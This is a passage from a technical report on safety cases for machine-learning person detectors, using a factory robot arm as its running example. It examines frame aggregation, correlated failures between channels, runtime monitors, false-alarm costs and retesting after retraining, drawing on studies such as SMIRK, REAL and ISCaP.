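The worker also keeps moving while the cameras collect the images. Nine images take 0.9 seconds, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.44 metres in that time. The arm will usually stop sooner, because it reacts to the first detection, but the calculation relies on all nine chances to detect the worker. The arm then takes half a second to halt, while the worker walks another 0.8 metres, so the cameras must have a clear view of the worker from at least 2.24 metres outside the arm's reach.

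That may be easy in an open hall. But if someone steps out from behind a cart 1.5 metres from the arm's reach, the detector gets only about four images, over 0.7 metres of walking, before it is too late for the arm to stop. The chance of four misses in a row is 0.4%. A faster camera would supply more images, but images taken closer together are more alike, so each one adds less information.

The rule also makes false alarms more likely. If the detector wrongly reports a person in 1% of images, and these errors are independent, almost 9% of nine-image series will contain at least one false alarm. Kurzidem and colleagues concentrate on misses and don't report a false-alarm rate. If false alarms and time didn't matter, the formula could make almost any detector look acceptable. For example, a detector that missed half of all people would need only 17 images.

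### Matching measures to weaknesses

Aggregation treats every miss alike, but the study also assigns a measure to each of the detector's three known weaknesses.

| Weakness | Chosen or proposed measure | Status in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Something hides part or all of the body | Three cameras at different angles | Installed |
| The person is crouching, lying or in another unusual pose | Motion detection without AI | Selected and included in the system's design |
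| The person wears unfamiliar clothing, such as a fire protection suit | More varied training images, or methods that adapt the model to them | Proposed |

The study reports no miss rate for the system with these measures in place, so it does not show how much any of them reduces the initial 25%. Kurzidem and colleagues write that implementing and evaluating the possible remedies will take another round of the cycle.

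The cameras are a sensible way to address occlusion, because a worker hidden by a box from one side may be visible from another. They are less likely to help with unusual poses, because someone crouching to tie a shoe looks unusual from all three angles, and all three views go to detectors with similar training.

Motion detection is more promising for that case because it doesn't depend on what a person looks like. It could also find a moving worker in a fire protection suit, and Fraunhofer IKS lists detecting people in protective gear among the uses of motion detection. But it can't find someone who stays still, such as an unconscious worker on the floor. Skoglund and colleagues propose a monitor for an AI system that estimates the charge of a car battery, and they note that if the monitor can't intervene in every kind of failure, the learned component keeps part of the safety requirement.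 The person detector would likewise still have to meet the safety requirement for people who don't move.

Motion detection also reacts to carts. Kurzidem and colleagues don't explain what the arm should do when the motion detector registers movement but the AI detector reports nobody. If the arm stops, it may also stop for carts, which the system is supposed to prevent. If it continues, motion detection doesn't help when the AI detector misses a worker, which is why it was added. One solution would be to ignore movement only where the AI detector has identified a cart. The arm would then stop for anything unidentified, and the dangerous error would be mistaking a worker for a cart, which the developers would need to measure separately.

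### SMIRK: an added check that caused misses

Other projects have measured their systems before and after a change. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system for a simulated car. The detector is now several years old, but the detailed results show how a measure meant to reduce one kind of error can increase another.

SMIRK's radar looks for objects the car would hit within four seconds. A detector then checks the camera image, and if it finds a pedestrian, the car brakes at full power. The system can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking when there is none. Borg and colleagues considered needless braking harder to control, because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses but can't do anything about a sudden full stop. They therefore allowed the detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within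 50 metres, but limited false alarms to 0.1% of images.

The detector alone raised too many false alarms, for example by mistaking cones and pyramids for people. The developers added a second neural network to check for unfamiliar inputs. It compresses the image of each detected object and tries to reconstruct it. It learned to do this on the training images, so a poor reconstruction suggests the object is unlike anything in them. In that case SMIRK doesn't brake. The check can only cancel a detection, so it can reduce false alarms but can't prevent a miss.

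The table compares the system with and without the check on two sets of simulated images. The developers used the first set during development, and an independent team used the second for verification.

| Error | Limit | Development test | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per image, within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.42% → 0.012% | 0.21% → 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 metres | 7% | 0.28% → 0.31% | 0.18% → 3.2% |
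| Five-image sequences with at least two misses, within 80 metres | 1% or 3% (see below) | 0.21% → 0.24% | 0.13% → 2.3% |

In the development test, the check removed almost all the false alarms and hardly affected the misses. On the verification images, it again removed most false alarms, but the miss rate within 50 metres rose almost 18-fold, to 3.2%. This is still below the 7% limit, so SMIRK passed. A team that had run only the development test would have thought the check hardly affected misses.

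Most of the extra misses were of one simulated person, a construction worker who was the only man in the verification images. Across all distances, the check added 2,762 misses on those images, and 2,546 of them were of him. His misses rose from 54 to 2,600, while those of the only woman rose from 74 to 87. The people in the training images wore casual or business clothes, so the check probably rejected detections of the worker because his clothing was unfamiliar. A car is quite likely to encounter road workers. A similar check on the robot arm's detector could reject a correct detection of someone in a fire protection suit.

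SMIRK had a further rule that could make such misses persist. Once the check had rejected an object, the system continued to reject it in later images. This rule was meant for a setting with only one object at a time, but it left the car unable to recover from a wrong rejection. However, the developers switched the check off for objects closer than 10 metres after finding that it couldn't reliably tell people from other shapes at that distance.

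Tests of the complete system didn't reveal that the check had raised the miss rate for the construction worker to about 4% of images. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, and the two collisions happened because the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres in front of the car. Only four of the scenarios involved the construction worker, and at that miss rate four successful runs were likely.

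The paper uses two different limits on repeated misses. The written requirement is that 99% of five-image sequences must have no more than one miss, which allows 1% to have more, but the results apply a limit of 3%. With the check, SMIRK's rate of 2.3% meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. Borg and colleagues don't explain the difference, which may be a simple mistake. But a reviewer needs to know which limit applied before the test, because it determines whether SMIRK passes.

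### REAL: fewer missed children, more needless braking

*From Failure to Alignment* illustrates REAL, its process for responding to failures, with a more recent example from June 2026, also in a driving simulator. The test system combines a pedestrian detector with a simple braking controller. In the first version, the detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes.

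The developers first tried a larger model and different detection thresholds. The new version missed fewer children but more often braked needlessly. The paper gives no figure for the needless braking, so readers can't judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile. The larger model's general accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, and its processing time rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds per image. The paper attributes late braking at short distances to the longer processing time. This seems doubtful, since a car at 50 km/h travels only about two centimetres in the additional 1.6 milliseconds.

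The other changes had these effects:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children, clear weather | Collision in 100% of the scenarios that had failed | 0% |
| The same training, with the simulator's fog set to 50% | Successful braking in 0% of runs | 100% |
| Brief retraining on a set of 50 failure examples | Missed children and failures in fog | Both still present, with less than 5% more confidence |
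| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collision with a child in 100% of runs | 8% (2 of 25) |

Comparing the two kinds of retraining is useful because a team that added only the 50 failures might have concluded that more data wouldn't help. But the numbers of runs are small. If the 25 runs were independent, two collisions would be compatible with a true rate of up to 23% at 95% confidence. The original fog experiment had five runs for each type of pedestrian. If the developers repeated it with the same number, five successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

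Gentle braking reduces the harm from uncertain detections without changing the model. But a threshold of 30% will also make the car slow down for more things that aren't people, and the paper doesn't report how often this happened. A robot arm could similarly slow down at a weak detection and stop at a strong one. Unnecessary slowdowns may be easier to accept in a factory, where no car is following close behind.

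### Changing the requirement

Sometimes none of the available measures is enough, and the developers ask the stakeholders to renegotiate the requirement. This can be reasonable, but it can also be a way to pass the test without reducing the risk.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, the team that builds a component must tell the people responsible for the surrounding system if the component doesn't fully meet its safety requirements, or if it meets them for only some of the inputs it is supposed to handle (Hawkins, 2025, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*). The team must also report the conditions in which the known weaknesses appear.

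Hawkins applies the standard to a stop-sign detector. The chosen model reached the required score of 0.90 with artificial haze up to a strength of 0.5. If the car may have to drive in thicker haze, its developers can't say the detector meets the requirement. Those responsible for the car might lower its speed in haze, add a sensor that works better in haze, or stop the car from driving itself. Each change would reduce the risk, and the detector's requirement could change as a result.

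The same reasoning applies to the robot arm. Suppose its operators slow it down so that it halts in a quarter of a second instead of half a second. A walking worker then covers 0.4 metres less while the arm stops, which gives the detector two more images. The developers can then justify a higher permitted miss rate per image, because the permitted rate of collisions hasn't changed. As with the runway signs, raising the permitted rate of collisions would mean openly accepting more risk.

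A requirement can also be wrong. For example, the developers may have assumed that people enter the zone 20 times an hour, but records show two entries an hour. Correcting the assumption is legitimate even if it helps the detector pass. The correction is more convincing if the records come from someone outside the team, and if the developers would have used the same records if those had shown 40 entries an hour.

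### Narrowing the ODD

Restricting the ODD can lower a measured miss rate without any change to the detector. Suppose 2,000 of the 7,532 people in the Fraunhofer test set were in situations that the developers decided to exclude, and Kurzidem and colleagues' detector had missed 1,400 of them. (These subgroup figures are invented.) Excluding them would leave 497 misses among 5,532 people, and the miss rate would fall from 25% to 9%. The hall becomes safer only if the excluded situations stop occurring there. If they continue, the detector will still miss people in them. Under the formula by Kläs and colleagues, the developers would have to count everyone outside the ODD as a possible miss in the safety case.

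A restriction is therefore a safety measure only if something enforces it. SMIRK's ODD was limited to clear daytime weather on rural roads, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A real car could use a light sensor or a clock to switch such a system off at night, but it would then lose the system's protection. Borg and colleagues also limited their pose requirement to upright people, so they didn't design SMIRK for someone sitting or lying on the road. No sensor can enforce that limit unless it can detect the person, so the limit is a useful warning about what the system can't do but doesn't protect anyone.

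REAL separates "valid" failures, which happen under conditions the system should handle, from "spurious" ones outside its scope. Its developers counted failures in 50% fog as valid because a car could plausibly meet such fog. They considered extreme fog a sign that they hadn't defined the limits of the ODD clearly enough. No actual stakeholders took part in the study, so the developers made these choices themselves. The distinction is sensible, but a team that draws the line after seeing the results can classify almost any failure as spurious. It would be better to define the exclusions before the test. If testing reveals a reason to change them, the team needs fresh images to test the detector in the revised ODD.

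For the robot arm, the three weaknesses need different decisions. A rule against crouching would be unrealistic, since workers drop things and tie their shoes. Large boxes could go on the carts, but the developers would have to check that workers don't carry them anyway when a cart is late. Fire protection suits are easier to exclude from planned work, though firefighters may enter the hall in an emergency. The factory could connect the arm's power supply to the fire alarm so that the arm is already off when they arrive.

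## How much credit an added safety measure deserves

Developers who add a safety measure usually want to divide the miss rate in the safety case by some factor. The simplest way to get that factor is to assume that failures are independent and multiply their probabilities. If a detector misses one person in ten and a second sensor also misses one in ten, the two together should then miss one in 100. Kurzidem and colleagues multiply this way across nine images, and Pai's binomial formula also assumes independence.

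The assumption is independence, which means that one failure doesn't change the probability of the other. Without it, the probability that channels A and B both miss a person is

P(A and B miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A misses)

The last factor is the conditional probability that B misses a person, given that A has missed them. If the failures are independent, it equals B's ordinary miss rate. If B misses everyone A misses, it is 1 and B adds no protection.

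Two channels often fail together because of a common cause, a single condition that makes both fail. In hardware this may be dirt or overheating, and engineers allow for it with a "beta factor", the share of one channel's failures that also disable the other. In perception the common cause is often in the scene. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of people in bright light and 19% of people in shadow, and half of the people are in shadow. Each detector misses 10% on average. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of light, together they miss (0.01² + 0.19²) / 2 = 1.8% of people, almost twice the 1% that multiplying the averages gives. If one detector instead missed 19% in bright light and 1% in shadow, together they would miss only 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.19%. A second channel is therefore most valuable when it is strong where the first is weak, which its average miss rate doesn't show.

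### Persistent misses set a floor for aggregation

Aggregation over frames uses the same camera and the same model a tenth of a second later, when most of what caused the first miss is still there. The following example is an illustration, not a measurement. Keep the average miss rate at the 0.2518 per image from the Fraunhofer test, but suppose that the detector misses 5% of people in every image. For the average to stay the same, the miss rate for everyone else must be about 0.212. The probability of nine misses in a row is then

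0.05 + 0.95 × 0.212⁹ ≈ 0.05 + 0.0000008 ≈ 0.05

This is about 12,000 times the 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ calculated by assuming independence. If ten people an hour entered the danger zone, the system would fail to detect someone every two hours on average. The problem can't be seen in the miss rate per image, which is the same in both cases.

Some misses persist only for a while. To represent these, the table adds a detector that, after missing one image, has a 70% chance of missing the next. All three detectors have the same average miss rate.

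| Assumption about the misses | Nine misses in a row | Thirty misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 70% chance that a miss follows a miss | 0.015 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5% of people missed in every image | 0.05 | 0.05 |

More images eventually solve the problem in the second row, but 30 images take three seconds, and a person walks 4.8 metres in that time. In the third row, more images cannot bring the failure rate below 5%.

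Aggregation can bring the miss probability below 10⁻⁵ per series only if the detector persistently misses fewer than one person in 100,000. Under the zero-failure rule, showing this would take about 300,000 separate encounters without a persistent miss. Developers can avoid the whole calculation by testing the detector with aggregation switched on and counting the encounters in which it never reports the person in time.

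### Evidence that misses persist

Researchers who work on tracking, which links detections of the same object over time, have known for years that a detector's misses can persist. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) describe a distant car that a laser-based detector detected for some time, missed for three time steps and then detected again. The likely causes were distance and the car's dark surfaces, which absorb laser light. If a tracker treats misses as independent, each with a probability of 5%, three in a row reduce its estimated probability that the car exists from 0.999 to 0.11. If the tracker allows for persistent misses, the estimate is still 0.875.

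The example shows how much the assumption can matter, but Motro and Ghosh argue that errors persist based on how detectors work, and don't measure how much they persist. Allowing for persistent misses improved their overall tracking score only slightly, from 86.4 to 86.6 with the strongest detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a simpler one. Allowing for persistent false alarms raised the simpler detector's score much more, from 60.6 to 74.7. A filter that requires several detections in a row will not remove a signpost that the detector mistakes for a car in every frame.

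Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car following another vehicle to a red light. They made the leading vehicle disappear from the car's perception at random, varying both the share of time it was visible and the length of the gaps. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the longest gap had a much larger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

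The result depends on the situation. When a pedestrian crossed the simulated car's path, frequent short losses of tracking were dangerous because the car treated each new detection as a new object and couldn't estimate the pedestrian's speed. Piazzoni and colleagues invented the errors instead of recording them from a real detector, so the experiment shows that long gaps are dangerous but doesn't measure how common they are.

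More recent work measures gaps in detection directly. *Following the Flow* (2026), on detecting small objects with cameras that record changes in brightness, reports the longest run of consecutive misses for each object, which is much closer to what a safety case needs than an average. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) tests whether pedestrian trackers can keep tracking a person through gaps of increasing length. It includes only people detected continuously for the half second before the gap, since a tracker needs that time to estimate their motion. Such a test would leave out a worker whom the detector has never found, and a tracker could not compensate for that failure.

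The clearest comparison of random and real misses comes from *Smart Surveillance* (2024), which tested "coasting", a method that keeps a lost person on the map by predicting their path. Deleting 30% of the detections at random cut the overall tracking score from 69.2 to 48.3, and coasting for up to three frames brought it back to 65.7. Coasting helped much less with people who overlapped with others in the original recordings. Three frames raised the share of them that the tracker found from 42.8% to 49.7%, and ten frames raised it to 56.7%. Coasting for ten frames also increased false positives from 53 to 302, because the tracker kept people who had really left. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is what one would expect if random misses are easy to bridge and real ones last longer.

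Tests on single images also reveal lasting causes of missed detections. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared the miss rates of several pedestrian detectors by pose and by which body parts were hidden. At one common setting, hiding a lower-body joint raised the miss rate by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the upper body and 5 for the head. The detectors also missed people significantly more often when their legs were aligned, and people in that pose are often standing still. Someone who stands behind a low cart for ten seconds presents the same difficulty in 100 successive images.

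### ISCaP's linking expression

Developers can bound the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors without always assuming that the errors are independent. The ISCaP template includes a formula, which Salay and colleagues call a linking expression, that calculates this bound from the error rates for single frames. Developers can use a different formula for each condition. If rain makes a detector misjudge the position of an oncoming car, the errors in successive frames may be roughly independent, because the drops are in different places each time. If the car's reflective surface causes the error, it will recur in every frame, so multiplying the single-frame error rates would be wrong.

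The case study uses a binomial formula. The car has at most 55 frames to detect the stationary car ahead, and a sequence with 14 or more misses counts as dangerous. With a cautious miss rate of 6.7% per frame in ordinary scenes, the probability of a dangerous sequence is 1.15 × 10⁻⁵. In crowded scenes, with a cautious rate of 11%, it is 2.06 × 10⁻³. Weighting these by how common each type of scene is gives a total of about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴.

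Salay and colleagues acknowledge that independence is reasonable only for typical cars. If the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably go on missing it, so such cars need their own linking expression. The omission could be serious. If one stationary car in 1,000 were unusual enough for the detector to miss it in every frame, the total would rise to about 1.1 × 10⁻³, which is 11 times as high. (The one in 1,000 is invented.)

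For the robot arm, a suitable linking expression for n images would be

P(no detection) ≤ s + (1 − s) × qⁿ

Here, s is an upper bound on the share of people whom the detector persistently misses, and q is the miss rate for everyone else. Developers would still have to justify treating the remaining misses as independent. If they know nothing about persistence, the only safe bound is the miss rate for a single image, so aggregation deserves no credit.

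A later application of ISCaP, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025), came close to that cautious extreme. It used the same scenario with a camera-based detector, but put a miss rate of 0.23 into the calculation without converting it to a rate for sequences. The resulting bound on dangerous misses is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, more than 2,000 times the 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ in the original case study. The miss rates per frame differ only by a factor of two to four, so the treatment of sequences accounts for nearly all of the difference between the bounds.

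Another solution is to set aside part of the permitted risk for persistent failures. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) do this in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*. Their safety framework, CORE, lets a robot work out from camera images which areas to avoid, such as the floor around a wet-floor sign. They note that an area that is hard to recognise now will probably still be hard to recognise a moment later. They therefore reserve a third of the total risk for situations in which the robot can't recognise the danger at all, and use cautious detection rates for the rest. From this they derive a guarantee that 90% of journeys will be safe.

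The method is sound if the reserved third is large enough, but Ravichandran and colleagues chose that share rather than measuring it. They treat their simulation results as confirmation. CORE succeeded in 28 of 30 runs (93%) on tasks designed to lead the robot into danger, and those runs consisted of six tasks repeated five times each. Even if all 30 runs were independent, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 20%.

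### What a second channel has to prove

A second channel can be another sensor, another model or a conventional algorithm. Kurzidem and colleagues selected motion detection without AI to help with unusual poses. Suppose the developers test both detectors on the same 1,000 approaches, with these invented results:

| | Motion detector finds the person | Motion detector misses the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
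| AI detector finds the person | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| AI detector misses the person | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

In this test of 1,000 people, the AI detector missed 10% and the motion detector missed 5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.5%, or five people, but they both missed 30. The motion detector therefore missed 30% of the people the AI detector missed, so adding it reduces the miss rate by a factor of about three, not the 20 expected under independence.

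Such a result is quite plausible, because many people in unusual poses are barely moving. Both channels could miss an unconscious worker on the floor, which is the case the developers added the second channel to handle. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* reports that detectors more often miss people with aligned legs, and a pedestrian standing that way at a kerb would also be harder for a motion detector to find.

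To claim credit, developers have to run both channels at the same time on the same people and measure how often the second channel misses people whom the first has missed. This takes more data than testing either channel alone, and the amount grows as the first channel improves, because its misses become rarer. By the zero-failure rule, claiming at 95% confidence that the motion detector catches 90% of the AI detector's misses requires 29 such misses, and the motion detector must catch all of them. If the AI detector misses 1% of people, collecting 29 misses would take about 2,900 approaches. A claim of 99% would require 299 misses and about 30,000 approaches.

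The 1,897 misses in the Fraunhofer test set would be a useful starting point if the researchers also kept the images just before and after each one, which motion detection needs. Many of the misses probably show the same few people in the same scenes, so they count for far fewer than 1,897 independent trials. The result would apply to the factory only if misses there had a similar mix of causes.

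When a system has several safety measures, each one deserves credit only for catching failures that the earlier ones missed. If extra cameras already find most people behind boxes, a motion detector that finds those same people adds little. The order of the measures doesn't change the combined miss rate, but it changes how much credit each one appears to deserve, so developers shouldn't add up improvements they measured separately.

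Some credit requires no evidence about joint failures. If either of two channels can stop the arm, together they can't miss more people than the better one misses alone. So if a conventional laser scanner meets the target by itself, the system does too, regardless of how well the AI detector performs, although the arm would then stop for carts as well as people.

### Errors shared by separately built systems

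Using two teams or two models doesn't ensure that their failures are independent. In an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program without consulting one another. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, so different programmers made mistakes on them.

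*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examines the same question for programs written by language models. Taking a majority vote among three or five programs achieved less than half the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. With three programs, all twelve models gained more when the added programs came from other models than when they came from the same model. However, the strongest pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, below the 0.98 that the better of the two reached alone.

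Question-answering models show a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, fewer than the best single model (90.5%). The robot arm has an advantage over a majority vote because it can stop when any one detector reports a person, but it will also stop for every detector's false alarms.

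Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several types of model on the same data and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. When the models predicted house prices, the errors of every pair were positively correlated. On images of everyday objects, the errors of two convolutional networks, the type of model traditionally used for images, were highly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of other types of model. Language models fine-tuned on the same financial texts shared errors more widely.

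Li and colleagues used small training sets and deliberately didn't optimise accuracy, so their figures won't apply to an industrial person detector. The pattern they found is still a reason to be wary of adding a second camera with a similar network trained on similar pictures. As a rough guide, if two detectors each miss 10% of people and their misses have an ordinary correlation coefficient of 0.7, both will miss the same 7.3% of people, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

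Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, show how to measure the overlap between object detectors before choosing how to combine them. Their "coverage" is the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, averaged over the images, and their "certainty" is the share that all of them get right. If two detectors both find a person in an image, only one finds a bicycle and neither finds a dog, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. The reliability of any voting scheme lies between the two, because voting cannot recover an object that every detector gets wrong.

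They propose using these measures to choose detectors whose errors complement each other, and they tested the approach on images from a driving simulator. Both measures count false alarms as well as misses, so coverage could be high even if every detector misses the same group of people. For the robot arm, developers should count the shared misses separately and examine what the missed people have in common, because misses caused by darkness call for a lamp, while those caused by an unusual pose call for a different kind of sensor.

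### Runtime monitors and what they catch

A runtime monitor watches the detector and triggers a safe reaction when the output seems unreliable. In the formula by Kläs and colleagues, the monitor's credit is d, the share of the detector's misses that it catches during operation. d is again a conditional rate, and the monitor has to catch the misses early enough for the arm to stop.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor called FAME on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The safety rule required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames, and the monitor checked this continuously. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. In 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or obstructions, the detector broke the rule in 31 without giving any sign of a problem, and the monitor caught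 29 of these failures.

The monitor detected 29 of 31 failures, but this sample is small. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 99%, so the monitor may miss one failure in five. It raised no false alarms in 100 runs, also a small sample, and Yang and Wang give an interval of 0 to 3.6% for the false-alarm rate. Both intervals apply only to the simulated scenarios, not to real traffic.

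The percentage is less informative than how the monitor caught failures and why it missed two. In one scenario, glare hid a pedestrian from the detector for 12 consecutive frames. The monitor raised an alarm because it had been tracking the pedestrian, who vanished without leaving the area. If the detector had missed the pedestrian from the start, the monitor would have had nothing to track. In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor missed them because it relied on the detector's labels and its rule didn't cover wrong ones.

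Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that the detector must not label a real pedestrian as a statue. But their formula for this rule depends on whether the object is a pedestrian, information that is available in the simulator but not to a monitor on the road. They also counted a failure whenever the detector broke the same rule that the monitor checks, so the figure of 29 out of 31 measures how well the monitor enforces its rule. A safety case would need separate evidence that enforcing the rule prevents collisions.

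Salvi and colleagues built a monitor that doesn't use the detector's output. It learns from past results in which conditions the detector is unreliable, using the weather, the type of road, the time of day, and the brightness and sharpness of the image, and expresses what it has learned in readable rules. They compared it with other monitors on the same driving images. These are the results for misses that could have caused a collision with a stationary car, as shares of all images:

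| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught | Dangerous misses left | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| Random alarms | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |

The monitor with readable rules caught none of the dangerous misses, although the abstract says it improved safety more than the existing monitors did. Salvi and colleagues attribute this to having already excluded the worst conditions from the ODD, which left little to gain. That explains why there were few dangerous misses, but not why the monitor caught none. The test was also small. The 0.50% corresponds to about 11 images, and a monitor that catches up to 24% of such misses could still catch none of 11. On this evidence the monitor deserves no numerical credit in a safety case, though its rules may still help developers define the ODD.

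The neural network caught most of the dangerous misses, but only by raising an alarm on more than three quarters of all images. Random alarms also catch some misses, so developers can't judge a catch rate without comparing it with the rate that the same number of random alarms would achieve.

### The cost of false alarms

Each added measure can increase the number of false alarms, whether or not it catches anything the other measures miss. If any of three measures can stop the arm, and each raises a false alarm on 1% of approaches, the arm will stop needlessly on up to 3% of them.

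Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated how many false alarms a monitor can raise before it does more harm than good. They studied simulated robot arms controlled by VLA models, which follow written instructions and camera images. When a monitor predicted that an attempt would fail, the robot stopped, reset and started again. An early stop saves the time that the robot would have wasted on a hopeless attempt, but a false alarm interrupts an attempt that would have succeeded. In simplified form, the break-even false-alarm rate is

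f* = p / (1 − p) × d × (saving per caught failure) / (cost per false alarm)

One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had made no progress for some time. For the first of two models, the share of attempts that failed (p) was 13.7%, and the share of those failures that the monitor caught (d) was 88%. Catching a failure saved the equivalent of only about 0.09 resets, because the alarms came late, while a false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets.

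| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures that the monitor catches | 88% | 52% |
| Break-even false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

Using the monitor was therefore worse than never intervening. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had set its threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on separate data, so the rate also rose on new attempts. Even a monitor that recognised every failure immediately would have been worse than never intervening if it raised false alarms on more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. Monitors did better where failures were more common. In one set of tests with a 34% failure rate, a different monitor reduced the total cost slightly.

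The response to an alarm also mattered. For the first model, only 14 of 66 failed attempts contained a moment from which the robot had a reasonable chance of succeeding by simply continuing. When the robot could also run a fixed recovery routine (pausing, releasing its grip if necessary and pulling back), the number rose to 34. Replacing the reset with this routine cut the monitors' added overhead to between a third and a thirteenth of its previous level, but still didn't make any of them clearly worthwhile for the two main models.

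These percentages don't carry over to a person detector, because mistakes in RESCUE lead only to lost time and resets, not injuries. An injury is far worse than a needless stop, so a safety monitor can be worth adding even if it raises many more false alarms for each failure it catches. But a person detector also fails far less often. Suppose a detector misses the person on one approach in 10,000, a monitor catches 90% of these misses in time, and the developers judge a collision to be as bad as 1,000 needless stops. The break-even false-alarm rate is then about 9% of approaches. If a better detector misses only one approach in 100,000, the break-even rate falls to 0.9%.

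A test like Yang and Wang's, with no false alarms in 100 runs and an upper limit of 3.6% on the false-alarm rate, would be enough for the first detector if each run counted as one approach. The second detector would need more than 300 runs without a false alarm. The figure of 1,000 stops is a value judgement, and the calculation doesn't replace the target for misses. If the arm meets that target only with the monitor, and the monitor stops the arm too often, the developers have to reduce its false alarms or find another measure before they can switch it off.

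## Re-establishing the evidence after each change

A test result applies only to the version tested. Retraining changes numerical weights throughout a detector, so a new version that finds a crouching worker the old one missed may also fail to detect a standing worker it used to find. The retrained detector is a new component, even if it has the same architecture and purpose. After several refinement cycles, much of the evidence in a safety case may come from versions that have since been replaced.

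Collecting all the evidence again after each change is often too expensive. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini write in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (2022) that repeating substantial operational testing for every new version of a self-driving car seems unaffordable. Developers therefore need to know which claims a change affects and how much of the old evidence they can keep.

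### How far a change spreads

Salay and colleagues designed ISCaP, their template for linking crash rates to errors in single frames, partly to limit the work of updating the evidence after a model changes. Its claims depend on the task, such as detecting cars ahead, not on the model that performs it. After retraining, developers measure the single-frame error rates again for each condition and recalculate the bounds that depend on them. They can keep the list of dangerous situations, the estimates of how often these arise, and the test sets.

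There are exceptions. If a car avoids busy roads because its detector performs poorly there, a better detector may change the car's routes and therefore how often each dangerous situation arises. Moving the car to another region changes how common rain or crowded scenes are. The formula that converts single-frame errors into dangerous sequences may also need rechecking, although Salay and colleagues don't list it among the claims to recheck. Their case study assumes that misses are independent from frame to frame, but a retrained model could have the same miss rate as the old one and miss the same car for more frames in a row.

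For the robot arm, the consequences of four common changes might look like this:

| Change | What the developers have to show again | What they can usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Misses and false alarms in each situation, how long misses persist, and the credit for other safety measures | The target, the demand rate and the description of the ODD |
| New detection threshold | The same measurements, though stored detection scores may be enough to recalculate them | The same, plus the claims about the training data |
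| New camera | The same measurements, on images from the new camera, plus timing and field of view | The target and the demand rate |
| Changed ODD | The list of hazards, the demand rate, the mix of situations and the coverage of the test data | Miss rates for situations that haven't changed |

It is easy to overlook that changing the component can also change how much credit other safety measures deserve. A motion detector that catches 70% of the people the old version missed may catch only 30% of those the new version misses, because the two versions miss different people.

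Small differences in new test results can greatly change the recalculated bound. In the ISCaP case study, the detector missed the car ahead in three of 67 crowded frames, and the bound on dangerous sequences was 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. If a retrained detector missed it in only one of those frames and performed as before in ordinary scenes, the same formulas would give a bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. This ninefold reduction would come from just two frames, which the developers might have used to decide what to fix.

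### Testing on the same images again

Keeping the test set makes retesting easier, but test images are good evidence only while they are a fresh sample of what the detector will encounter. They are no longer a fresh sample once developers study the images the detector missed and train it to avoid those misses.

Suppose a detector misses 2% of people, and the misses come from 200 rare situations that each occur once in 10,000 approaches. A test of 299 approaches will contain about six misses. The developers collect images of those six situations and retrain the detector on them, which fixes all six and makes nothing else worse. The retrained detector then passes the same test without a miss, which would support a miss rate below 1% under the zero-failure rule. But its true miss rate has fallen only from 2% to 1.94%, and it would have had a 0.3% chance of passing a test of 299 fresh approaches.

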